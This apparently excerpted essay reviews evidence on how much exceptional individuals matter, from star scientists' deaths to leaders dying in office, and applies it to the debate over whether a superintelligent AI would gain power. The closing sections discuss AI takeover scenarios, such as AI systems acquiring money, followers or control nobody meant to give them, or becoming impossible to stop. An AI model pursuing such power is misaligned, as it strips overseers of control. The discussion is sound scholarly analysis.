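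Researchers can study how much one outstanding person matters by looking at sudden deaths and dismissals. When someone is lost for reasons unrelated to the work, they can compare what happens next with what happens in similar places that lost nobody. This is closer to an experiment than comparing universities with and without famous professors, because good universities attract able people in the first place.

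### When a star scientist dies

In *Superstar Extinction* (2008), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still active in research, at an average age of 57. Each had on average 47 coauthors on the staff of American medical schools. The researchers compared these coauthors with similar scientists whose eminent coauthor had not died.

After the star's death, the coauthors' yearly output fell by about 8%, with each paper weighted by how often other papers cite the journal it appeared in. Part of the drop came from losing papers they would have written with the star, but their output of other papers fell too. The drop became clear only after three or four years and showed no sign of reversing, which makes grief an unlikely cause.

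Coauthors whose topics were most similar to the star's lost the most, about 12%. Those who had worked in the same place as the star lost no more than those far away, and a star's links to grant committees made no clear difference. Losses were larger when the star's papers had many citations, but not when the star had unusually large grants. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas more than a patron, although they could not test whether the stars had influenced journal editors.

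An 8% fall in output across 47 coauthors equals the output of nearly four average coauthors, on top of the star's own lost work. A 5% fall, the low end of the researchers' range, equals the output of a little over two. That is a substantial effect for one person. But the researchers chose stars by their grants, citations, patents and prizes, and nobody knows their test scores. The study also leaves out what the coauthors had gained while the star was alive, and it does not follow people who never worked with the star.

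*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined 3,076 narrow subfields in which 452 star scientists had worked before they died. Its title comes from the physicist Max Planck's remark that new scientific truths triumph because their opponents eventually die. A computer program identified the subfields from the content of papers, and the researchers compared them with some 31,000 subfields whose stars had survived.

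| Papers in the subfield after the star's death | Change compared with similar subfields |
|---|---|
| By the star's former coauthors | Down 20.7% |
| By everyone else | Up 8.6% |
| In total, leaving out the star's own papers | Up 5.2%, which could be chance |

The coauthors' decline looks bigger, but they had written only about 11% of the papers, and within five years the newcomers had fully made up for the decline. Most of the newcomers had done little or no work in the subfield before. They were more likely to draw on recent research and less likely to cite the star. The increase was largest among the most cited papers, with about 38% more in the top 1% and almost no change in the number of little-cited papers.

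Few of the stars could have deliberately kept outsiders away, because in their last five years only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge government grant applications, and only three edited journals. Fields grew more after the deaths of more eminent stars, so Azoulay and colleagues suggest that newcomers had been reluctant to challenge a famous name.

The totals leave out everything the stars would have written. The newcomers presumably published less in the fields they came from, and they built on subfields that the stars had helped create. The result therefore does not show that the subfields were better off without their stars. The researchers also warn against applying it to fields organized very differently, such as pure mathematics or particle physics. Within the life sciences, it suggests that a star's death changes who does the research and which ideas they use more than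 it changes how much research gets done.

### Professors dismissed in Nazi Germany

A university can also lose many of its best people at once. In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law to remove Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which employed most German professors. By the end of 1934 the government had dismissed 18% of the country's mathematics professors. Göttingen, one of the world's leading centres, lost more than half of its mathematicians, while some departments lost nobody.

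Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, used this difference to estimate how much professors affect their doctoral students' careers. He followed everyone who earned a mathematics doctorate at a German university between 1923 and 1938, and measured each department's quality by how often other researchers cited its professors. A student in a department one standard deviation better was 13 percentage points more likely to publish the dissertation in a leading journal and 10 points more likely to become a full professor. The student also received 6.3 more lifetime citations, compared with an average of about 11.

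*Peer effects in science*, also by Waldinger, finds no evidence, however, that the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their jobs became less productive after losing good colleagues at their own university. This fits the American result that nearby coauthors lost no more than distant ones. Doctoral students depend on the scientists at their own university, while established scientists can get ideas by post from anyone working on the same problem.

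In *Bombs, brains, and science* (2016), Waldinger later compared German universities' loss of scientists with their loss of buildings to Allied bombing. He estimated that losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations and that the damage lasted. Losing 10% of its facilities reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. According to a summary published by the London School of Economics, losing the best scientists did the most harm, but the comparison may not hold today because research now relies much more on expensive equipment. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026) make a similar point in *The returns to physical capital* about specialized instruments that a laboratory can't simply buy.

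Most of the dismissed mathematicians emigrated, many of them to the United States, so other countries gained some of what Germany lost. The German studies are therefore much better evidence of what outstanding scientists contribute to a department or a country than of what the world would have lost if they had never lived.

### Leaders who died in office

Scientists compete with thousands of others, but a country has only one president at a time. Simply comparing economic growth under different leaders can't show how much leaders matter, because growth also affects who stays in power. The encyclopedia entry *National Leadership and Economic Growth* notes that coups are less likely when the economy is growing, and that American presidents are less likely to win re-election in a recession.

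In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) studied 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000. They compared each country's average economic growth in the five years before the death with its average in the five years after.

Growth varies from year to year, so luck alone would produce some change around a leader's death. In these countries, the SD of yearly growth was about 6 percentage points, so the difference between two five-year averages would by chance have an SD of 6 × √(2/5), or 3.8 points. Around the deaths, the variance of this difference (its SD squared) was 31% larger than luck alone would produce. If that excess comes from the difference between the old leader and the new one, a leader one SD better than average raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. After ten years, the country would be about 16% richer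 than under an average leader.

Growth did not rise or fall on average after the leaders died, because some were better than their successors and others were worse. In China, growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% afterwards. Jones and Olken repeated the test as if the leaders had died five or six years earlier and found no unusual changes, so a flaw in the method probably doesn't explain the result.

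The effect came from autocracies, where a one-standard-deviation increase in leader quality raised growth by 2.1 percentage points. It was strongest where the ruler faced no political parties or legislature. No effect was found in democracies, but only 22 of the leaders who died had led democracies, so a moderate effect could have gone undetected.

A result about leaders in general is a poor guide to any particular leader, and people who credit an economic miracle to a great leader or blame a slump on a bad one are usually guessing. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, tried to estimate how much 650 leaders contributed to economic growth, and could distinguish only about 45 of the contributions from zero. Average growth during a leader's time in office was such a poor measure that assuming all leaders were equally good gave more accurate results. The best estimate of a leader's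 contribution was about a sixth of the difference from usual growth. If growth was three percentage points above usual, the leader should get credit for about half a point.

Both studies measure leaders only by how fast the economy grows under them, which could reflect honesty, caution or sensible advisers as easily as intelligence. The closest thing to a test of whether intelligence matters comes from hereditary monarchs, who inherited power whether or not they were clever. *History's Masters* (Ottinger and Voigtländer, 2025) found that European states did better under rulers of higher cognitive ability. *Do Leaders Matter?* (2021), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of an earlier version of the paper, reports that the data covered 331 monarchs between 990 and 1800. An increase of one standard deviation in a ruler's ability was associated with an improvement of 0.7 standard deviations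 in the state's performance.

These ability ratings come from historical records, so they have the same weakness as Catharine Cox's IQ estimates for geniuses. Historians may call a king clever because his reign went well. To avoid this problem, Ottinger and Voigtländer compared rulers by how inbred they were. Royal families married their relatives for centuries, and the children of close relatives tended to have lower ability. States with more inbred rulers did worse, as one would expect if ability mattered. But inbreeding also damages health and fertility, and even a clever king could weaken a state if he was sickly and had no heir. The method is also better at showing the harm done by very incapable rulers than the benefit of exceptionally able ones.

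Ottinger and Voigtländer found that a ruler's ability mattered only where no parliament held him in check, a pattern also seen with modern autocrats. A leader's impact seems to depend at least as much on the power of the office as on the person. An unchecked ruler of ordinary ability can change more lives, for better or worse, than a far abler professor.

### Discoveries made more than once

Besides studying what happened in the years after deaths and dismissals, researchers can test whether a scientist was replaceable by looking for other people who made the same discovery. In 1922, *Are Inventions Inevitable?* by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both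 designed telephones. Ogburn and Thomas argued that once a culture has the necessary knowledge, somebody will take the next step.

By 1961 Robert Merton, another sociologist, had examined 264 such cases with Elinor Barber. He called them multiples, and thought most discoveries with one discoverer would have been multiples too, except that scientists who learn that somebody has beaten them usually stop and never publish.

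But Merton's figures may have another explanation. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching for one of 1,000 apples on a tree, with chance alone determining how many hands land on each apple.

| People reaching for the same apple | Apples expected | Merton's cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | unknown |
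| One | 368 | not included |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |
| Five or more | 4 | 17 |

The match is close for two to four people, yet no apple in this orchard is certain to be picked. More than a third stay on the tree, and most of the picked apples have only one picker. Merton had no count of discoveries made by just one person, so his list can't show whether science resembles this orchard or a world in which several people are ready to make each discovery.

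Another objection is that people credited with the same discovery may have discovered different things. The historian Thomas Kuhn studied a dozen people who supposedly discovered the conservation of energy between 1830 and 1850, and found that they had not all said the same thing. Describing a discovery more loosely increases the number of people who can be credited with it. People listed as independent discoverers may also have known of each other's work.

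In a multiple discovery, the first discoverer's contribution is the time saved before someone else gets there, which can be a few hours or several decades. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and biologists rediscovered them around 1900. If his contemporaries had paid attention, his work could have put genetics a generation ahead. Bell and Gray, by contrast, went to the patent office on the same day.

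In Merton's view, an exceptional scientist is worth a good number of merely able ones. He pointed out that the physicist Lord Kelvin took part in at least 32 multiples, which are discoveries made independently by more than one scientist. Other people could have replaced Kelvin in each of them, but it would have taken many people to replace him in all of them.

### Teams and the burden of knowledge

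Scientists increasingly work in groups. Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi studied 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents for *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (2007). In science and engineering, the average paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. Papers by teams also received more citations, and this advantage grew over time. By the end of the period, a team's paper in these fields was about six times as likely as a solo paper to get at least 1,000 citations.

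That does not mean a given scientist would do better work in a team. Successful researchers attract collaborators, and a paper with five authors takes five people's time. *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) reports that small teams are more likely to introduce new ideas, which larger teams then develop.

Jones, who also worked on the study of national leaders, offers an explanation in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). As knowledge accumulates, newcomers have more to learn before they can advance a field. They can study for longer or specialize, and if they specialize, they need colleagues who know the rest of the field. American patent records fit this account. The age at which inventors got their first patent rose by more than half a year per decade, while inventors changed fields less often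 and worked in larger teams.

The burden of knowledge could make exceptional ability either more or less valuable. Someone who learns twice as fast can master two specialities while her colleagues master one, and may see a connection they would miss. But each speciality is a smaller part of what is known than it was in Newton's day, and even she doesn't have time to learn everything.

### Whether groups have an intelligence of their own

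If teams do most research, it matters whether the team with the cleverest members does best. Anita Woolley and her colleagues tested this in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010) with 699 people, who worked in groups of two to five. The groups solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements and negotiated over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, as individuals do on mental tests, and a single factor accounted for about 43% of the variation in performance.

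Members' intelligence predicted this factor only weakly, with correlations of 0.15 for the group's average score and 0.19 for its highest score. Groups did better if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and if nobody dominated the conversation. Groups with more women also did better, largely because women scored higher on the test of reading emotions.

Later work has challenged both parts of this result. In three similar experiments, reported in *Smart Groups of Smart People* (2017), Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta found that individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. Neither equal turns at speaking nor the number of women made a clear difference. In the same year, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalyzed data from earlier studies and found little support for a general factor of group intelligence.

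Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others replied in 2021 with an analysis of 22 studies and 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and how well members worked together predicted it better than their individual skills did. Some of these researchers had originally proposed the idea, and the question is still open. Both the members' ability and the way they cooperate seem to matter. These experiments used short tasks and mostly ordinary participants, so they can't show what one person from the top 1 in 10,000 adds to a group that works together for ten years.

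### Test scores and the wealth of nations

Garett Jones, an economist at George Mason University, argues that a person's intelligence benefits other people more than it benefits that person. Within a country, one more IQ point is associated with about 1% higher pay, while one more point in a country's average IQ is associated with about 6% higher output per worker. At those rates, a 15-point gap would correspond to a 16% difference in pay between two people and a 2.4-fold difference in output per worker between two countries.

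In his book *Hive Mind*, Jones suggests several reasons why the national figure is larger. People with higher scores save more, which gives a country more capital. They cooperate more in experiments where the same players meet repeatedly, and they may be better-informed voters. Making modern products also requires many people to do their part without a mistake, so each careful worker makes the others more productive. If Jones is right, an able person contributes much more than their earnings reflect.

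Many of the national averages come from a seriously flawed collection by the psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen. Some averages rest on small or unrepresentative samples, and for many countries they had no data and used figures from neighbouring countries. Lynn and Vanhanen put the average in sub-Saharan Africa below 70. Jelte Wicherts, Conor Dolan and Han van der Maas reviewed the published studies in 2010 and arrived at about 82, and they doubted that the tests measured the same thing there as in Europe. In Jones's defence, international school tests, which use much better samples, also predict national income, but they measure the quality of schools as well as the ability of pupils.

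Even perfect data would not show that intelligence makes countries rich. Wealth pays for food, health care and schooling, all of which raise test scores, and good government could improve both scores and incomes. China's economic growth sped up too suddenly after Mao to have come from a rise in its people's ability. Jones could answer that China had the potential to grow once its government stopped preventing it. That is plausible, but it makes policy at least as important as ability.

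Migrants' earnings suggest the same. Jones and Joel Schneider found in 2010 that each additional point in the average IQ of an immigrant's home country predicted about 1% higher wages in the United States, the same as for an individual's own IQ. If migrants' own intelligence explained the full 6% difference, those from poor countries would remain poor after they moved. Most earn far more instead, because they have joined a richer economy. Jones says this supports his view that people benefit from more able neighbours, but better laws, more machinery or more capital could also explain it.

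An average score also gives little information about the highest scorers. Heiner Rindermann and James Thompson (2011) compared 90 countries and concluded that the scores of the most able 5% mattered most for national wealth. However, countries with high averages nearly always have high scores at the top too, so the two effects are very hard to separate.

### Culture and individual brains

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes human success even less to individual intelligence. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he argues that people live almost everywhere on Earth because they learn from one another and pass on techniques that no single person could have invented.

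One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, which crossed Australia in 1860 and 1861. When their supplies ran out, the explorers tried to live on nardoo, a fern that local Aboriginal people ate. They did not prepare it in the traditional way, which removes a substance that destroys vitamin B1, and Burke and Wills died. They were not stupid, but they lacked knowledge that had taken many generations to build up.

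Henrich also cites an experiment in which Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to apes and two-year-old children. The children did about as well as chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantity and cause, but were much better at learning from a demonstration. One can object that a two-year-old's brain is far from mature, and that human adults would easily beat chimpanzees at all of these tasks. Henrich would answer that the adults have had decades to learn from their culture.

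In 2004 he described the process with a mathematical model. Everyone in a group of *N* people tries to copy its most skilled member. Most copies are worse than the original, typically by an amount α, but they vary, with a spread of β. A few people get lucky and improve on what they copied, and the next generation copies the best of them. The average skill changes in each generation by:

−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

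Skill therefore grows only if the group is large enough. The group needs about 600 people if α is seven times β, and about 4,500 if the skill is harder to copy and α is nine times β. Smaller groups gradually lose the skill, even if their members are just as intelligent. Henrich thinks this is why Tasmanians seem to have stopped using some tools after rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia. Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2016) dispute this. They found little good evidence that population size explains such changes, and people may have stopped making tools they no longer needed.

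In the model, the best performer is still important because everyone in the next generation copies that person. Unlike in the usual picture of genius, a large population produces better performers by chance, without anyone being more intelligent.

Experiments have tested how far people can improve a technology without understanding it. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2019) asked people to adjust weights on a wheel so that it would roll down a track faster. Each person in a chain saw the previous person's last settings. The wheels got faster along the chain, but people's understanding of why did not improve. But when François Osiurak and colleagues (2021) partly repeated the experiment, understanding improved along with the wheels. They concluded that reasoning about how things work is an important part of technological progress.

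A wheel with four movable weights is also much easier to improve by trial and error than a vaccine or a proof in number theory. Henrich's argument mostly concerns differences between societies or periods. Accumulated knowledge explains why an engineer today can build things that an equally intelligent person in 1500 could not, but not why one engineer produces so much more than another with the same education and access to the same books.

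## Whether the human evidence extends beyond the human range

Psychologists and economists can compare very able people only with other people. Some AI researchers expect companies to build a superintelligence, meaning a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. How much power it would have is in dispute, and those who expect it to have little often point to the careers of very able people. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

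1. The most intelligent people have only limited power, and most powerful people are not exceptionally intelligent.
2. Intelligence would bring power to machines in much the same way as it brings power to people.
3. Therefore a machine more intelligent than any person need not be very powerful.

This argument is a good answer to anyone certain that a superintelligence would overpower humanity, but it does not show that this outcome is unlikely. The first premise also needs to be qualified, since the most able people hold few powerful positions largely because there are so few of them. Most of the disagreement is about the second premise.

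### Why sceptics expect limited power

The AI researcher François Chollet made the argument most directly in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) quotes much of it. Chollet wrote that if brains alone determined how well people solve problems, the rare people with IQs far outside the normal range would solve supposedly unsolvable problems and take over the world. They do neither, so he concluded that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture as well as a brain, and that an AI with a superhuman brain in a human body would probably achieve no more than a clever person does today.

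Kevin Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, argues that intelligence has no single scale. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and nobody can rank a squirrel, a parrot and an octopus by intelligence. He expects AI systems to think differently from people rather than rank above them on one scale. Kelly also rejects "thinkism", his word for the belief that only a lack of thinking power holds back progress. He argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

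Katja Grace argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that human power comes mainly from sharing knowledge. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average American today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans because he benefits from what millions of other people worked out. Grace says geniuses today live much like everyone else, and she cites a very rough estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. She argues that an AI's power would also depend on what society let it do. It might not be able to own property or keep what it earned, and employers might prefer workers whose motives they understood better.

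The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate capability from power in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that "slippery concepts" such as superintelligence have clouded people's reasoning about advanced AI (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They expect people and organizations to keep control, and a growing share of human work to be controlling AI. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, they consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent.

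The most recent version is by Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who often interviews AI researchers. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), he argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. An American president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate, not because he can outthink everyone else. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Like Garett Jones, Patel thinks intelligence benefits societies more than individuals.

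Patel suspects that extreme power may be less closely related to skill at abstract reasoning than to height. The Swedish army data are evidence against this, at least for business, since heads of large companies stood out more for cognitive ability than for height. Patel still expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, and he accepts that a digital mind could have a politician's skills and drive. But he doubts that getting better at tasks like coding brings much power.

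Adam Elkus adds in *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023) that other people get in the way of clever plans. Vladimir Putin planned the invasion of Ukraine largely alone, and his subordinates told him what he wanted to hear. Uber and Lyft drivers colluded to trick the companies' software into raising prices. An AI that needed people to act for it would face the same lies and tricks, although Elkus admits that this does not decisively rule out an AI takeover. The Putin example shows how a powerful man can fail for lack of good information, but it is weak evidence about how a much better judge of informants would have done.

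### The case for a much longer scale

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks people are too similar for their differences to show what intelligence can do. His 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, on the website Read the Sequences, includes two diagrams. The first shows how intelligence looks in everyday life, with "village idiot" at one end of a line and Einstein at the other. In the second, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the left end of a line that continues far to the right.

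In his MIRI reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky gives a genetic reason for placing people so close together in intelligence. Suppose a new mental ability required ten genes, and half the population had each one. Parents' genes are reshuffled in every child, so only about one person in a thousand would have all ten (0.5¹⁰ = 1/1,024), too few for natural selection to favour the ability strongly. Complicated mental machinery must therefore be common to nearly everyone, and Einstein had a very good version of the standard brain, not a new kind. This is a good reason to doubt that geniuses have faculties other people lack. But it doesn't show that small variations in the same machinery matter little, and the careers of gifted children suggest they matter a good deal.

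In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly compares the gap between a superintelligent AI and humans to the gap between an average person and a beetle or a worm, rather than between a scientific genius and an average person. He also lists the skills that would make such a system powerful, including strategy, persuasion, hacking and technology research. A system good enough at improving itself could acquire the skills it lacked.

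A much more capable opponent might also use methods that nobody could foresee. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky gives the example of someone in 1517 who sees the design of an air conditioner. They would not have recognized it as a way to cool a house, because nobody yet knew how the pressure of a gas affects its temperature. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue that people can be confident of losing to a superintelligence without knowing how, just as a beginner can be confident of losing to a chess champion without knowing the moves. But this argument works only if struggles for power resemble chess, which Patel denies. He thinks strategy games give people the wrong intuitions, because their designers remove everything except strategic reasoning.

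Yudkowsky comes closest to measuring the returns to intelligence in a 2013 paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which he summarizes in the MIRI reply. Human ancestors' brains grew over the last few million years. Brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection enlarges them only if the extra tissue improves survival and reproduction enough to make up for the energy it uses. Yudkowsky concludes that the returns to brain size increased over this period, presumably because the brain's "software" was improving too.

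The fossil record is evidence against the idea that extra intelligence stopped being useful just above chimpanzee level. But Yudkowsky infers returns measured in offspring, not in power over the world. Those returns could have risen because people had more useful culture to learn, or because their neighbours' brains were also growing. Even if the returns rose as the brain's software improved, enlarging a present-day brain would not necessarily help more than the last enlargement did.

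### Two meanings of intelligence

Patel began thinking about the problem when someone asked him to define intelligence. He answered that it was the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains, and the person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world. Patel writes that, by this definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

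If intelligence means the ability to achieve goals, it is linked to power by definition. Someone who can achieve almost any goal is powerful, whether because of a brilliant mind or an obedient army. By this definition, a weak system cannot be superintelligent, but we also cannot infer from a system's test scores that it is superintelligent. The studies of gifted children instead treat intelligence as performance on tests, and it takes evidence to show how much power that brings.

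Switching between the two meanings partway through an argument causes confusion. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon say the standard argument that superintelligence threatens human existence does this, because one premise is about general intelligence and another is about instrumental intelligence, meaning skill at reaching whatever goals one has. Häggström (2021) discusses their criticism and defends the argument. Chollet makes a related complaint in an interview, *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, that the idea of AI rapidly improving itself depends on an implicit definition of intelligence.

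Sceptics can make the same mistake in the other direction. A weak relation between IQ and power is evidence about IQ, and IQ tests don't measure how well someone persuades people, negotiates or judges whom to trust. A superintelligence would by definition be better than people at nearly all of these things. A reader replying to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum observed that a great physicist may be hopeless with people, while a politician may have no idea what physics makes possible. People with different strengths need one another, but a single AI could combine those strengths. Patel's argument is therefore more convincing about a system that is brilliant only at science and programming than about a superintelligence.

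It would help to compare how well people would achieve a variety of goals if they started with the same money, friends and position. Stalin, a cobbler's son, might still rank high on this measure, but a king would get no credit for inheriting a throne. Evidence could then show how much power this ability brings and how closely it is related to IQ.

Kelly would object that no single ranking of this kind exists. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* partly supports him, because it argues that an excellent IQ score does not justify assuming that an AI has broad abilities. By the same reasoning, a silly mistake does not prove that an AI lacks them. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* finds Kelly's argument unconvincing and considers it almost certain that machine intelligence will eventually surpass ours. Two minds with many abilities are hard to rank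 only if each is better at something. If a machine were better than every person at planning, persuasion, programming and research, we could call it more able without a single scale.

### Extending the slope

Even if everyone agreed on a definition and had a scale that continued past the human range, evidence about people would not settle how much a superintelligence could achieve. The table shows three invented relations between ability and output, with an average person's output set at 1.

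| SDs above the human average | Steady growth | Growth that levels off | Growth that speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| 8 | 26 | 14 | 35 |
| 12 | 130 | 19 | 340 |
| 20 | 3,300 | 20 | 82,000 |

Up to four SDs, roughly the level of SMPY's rarest group, the three columns differ by at most about a tenth, so a study of a few hundred people could not distinguish them. At 20 SDs, the highest figure is about 4,000 times the lowest. Chollet therefore can't assume that the human slope continues, and Yudkowsky can't assume that the step from chimpanzees to people will repeat.

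In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky mainly objects that human careers are weak evidence of what minds beyond the human range could do. He imagines a world in which a mind with a brain a hundred times the size of John von Neumann's, running a million times faster, could do extraordinary things. Von Neumann might have been no more impressive in that world than he was in ours, so his career hardly helps us decide whether we live in that world.

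The strength of this evidence depends on how likely those careers would be if returns level off just above the human range, and how likely if they continue. Suppose the chances were 95% and 80% respectively. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should then put the chance of levelling off at 54%. SMPY's results show returns continuing at least to the top 1 in 10,000, which gives little support to the objection that 80% is far too high because steep returns should already be visible among the ablest people.

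How far returns can continue also depends on the task. Grace calls the room for improvement above human performance "headroom". Tic-tac-toe has none, because people can already play it perfectly. Forks have little, because existing forks already provide most of the value a fork can. Weather is chaotic, so even a far better forecaster might not predict much further ahead. Tasks that people do slowly or by clumsy methods, such as arithmetic, should have more headroom.

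Kelly asks why humans could not already be at or near the maximum of intelligence, since everything physical seems to be finite. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky answers that a finite limit can still be far above the human level, just as a supernova's heat is finite but nobody could survive it. Games also show that people can be well short of the maximum without knowing it. AlphaGo Zero, a program for playing the board game Go, surpassed all human players after three days of playing against itself, without studying any human games. But Go has exact rules and a program can easily play millions of practice games, whereas nobody can practise running a country that way.

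### Chimpanzees and culture

The most able members of one species do not mark the limit for all minds. As Yudkowsky points out in the MIRI reply, even the smartest chimpanzees do not build rockets, yet people have walked on the Moon. Inferring the limits of intelligence from human geniuses could fail in the same way. But the comparison does not show that the next step up in intelligence would bring a similar jump in power.

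No one has ever built a Moon rocket alone. People with brains much like ours lived for well over 100,000 years with little more than fire and simple tools. This fits the view, held by Grace and by Joseph Henrich, that human power comes mainly from shared knowledge.

Comparing humans with chimpanzees mixes a difference in brains with a difference in culture. A few unusual cases help separate the two. In his 2017 essay, Chollet cited children who grew up in the wild and never acquired ordinary language or behaviour, despite having human brains. Conversely, the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki in their home around 1950, and she learned to say only about four words. These cases are imperfect evidence, because feral children may have suffered other harm and chimpanzees' throats are poorly suited to speech. Still, they suggest that human-level achievement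 requires both a human brain and a human culture, so their contributions cannot be neatly separated.

In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky warns against concluding that a mind must always learn slowly from a society. Human sight fails to develop properly without light in childhood because evolution could rely on light. Evolution could also rely on children growing up among other people, but an engineer might design a mind that needs much less of this. An AI can get much of human culture by reading. Grace thinks AI systems would probably be better than people at this, although some knowledge exists only in habits, personal relationships and the layout of factories.

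The role of culture also raises the question of whether to compare a machine with one person or with a whole society. Grace notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even with von Neumann among them. If progress is the sum of everyone's work, a single machine twice as able as a typical person adds about as much as two more people. But if a proof is too hard for any living mathematician, hiring more mathematicians may not help, and a machine slightly better than the best of them could outdo them all. Grace acknowledges this possibility in a footnote.

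Yudkowsky's example in the MIRI reply is a chess game that Garry Kasparov won, playing alone against thousands of people on the internet led by four chess masters. Adding more minds therefore does not always make up for an opponent's greater ability. But a crowd voting on chess moves is poorly organized, so the result is weak evidence of how one mind would do against a well-run company.

### Advantages that near-equals hide

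People often reply to Patel that human intelligence varies too little to determine who becomes powerful. In chess, for example, a real advantage can be hard to see when the gap in Elo ratings is small.

| Rating gap | Stronger player's expected share of points |
|---|---|
| 20 | 53% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

Someone who only watched chess players rated 20 points apart would need hundreds of games to notice the higher-rated player's advantage, and might conclude that chess depended mostly on luck and confidence. Politics could be similar. A presidential candidate competes with others who have also beaten many rivals, and each side can respond to the other's clever moves. An opponent with a much larger advantage might win nearly every time.

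Grace anticipates this reply and doubts that people are so nearly equal. The best and worst human chess players are about 2,000 rating points apart. According to guesses she found online, amateurs are 400 to 2,800 points better than a player who moves at random. If those amateurs are the weakest human players, the human range covers 42% to 83% of the distance from random moves to the best human play. Chess programs also took about four decades to get from amateur level in the 1950s to champion level in 1997, much longer than one would expect if the human range were tiny.

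These figures are weak evidence against placing all people close together on the scale. Much of the gap between chess players comes from practice, so it doesn't measure how far apart they are in intelligence. The time programs took to cross the human range depended on computer speed and how many people worked on the problem. The figures also don't cover the part of Yudkowsky's line above the best human player, which matters most to the dispute.

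Even a very large gap in intelligence does not guarantee control. Grace notes that elephants do not rule gnats. People are far more intelligent than mosquitoes, yet mosquitoes still kill hundreds of thousands of people a year by spreading malaria. However, people have eliminated malaria from most of Europe and North America, and mosquitoes could do nothing deliberate to prevent it. A large advantage in intelligence seems to bring control mainly when the more intelligent side has a strong reason to want it and the means to act.

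### What would change each side's mind

Grace describes how the world might look if her objections are right. Each AI system would contribute more to technology than the best human geniuses, but less than society as a whole. The systems' owners would collect the proceeds, and the systems would gain little power because they lacked rights and positions. Grace would have reason to reconsider if AI systems steadily acquired money, followers or control that nobody had meant to give them. Patel would have reason to reconsider if a system trained mainly for science and programming proved just as good at winning trust and authority.

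Narayanan and Kapoor made a more specific prediction in 2025, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or persuading people to act against their own interests. A large, repeatable AI advantage at either task would be evidence against this prediction. Kelly admits that he could be wrong and that someone might discover a universal measure of intelligence. He also predicted that no AI system would be general-purpose. Language models are already some evidence against that, since a single model can program, translate and discuss law.

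The opposite results would count against Yudkowsky and Soares's view. For example, AI systems might pass the best people at most tasks and then hardly improve, despite huge increases in computing power and better training methods. Or systems far beyond the best people might pursue ambitious goals freely for years and gain no more influence than a talented employee. A system that stayed weak but had neither freedom nor ambitious goals would not be enough evidence. Waiting for evidence is also riskier if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, because the most convincing proof would be a system that people could no longer stop.

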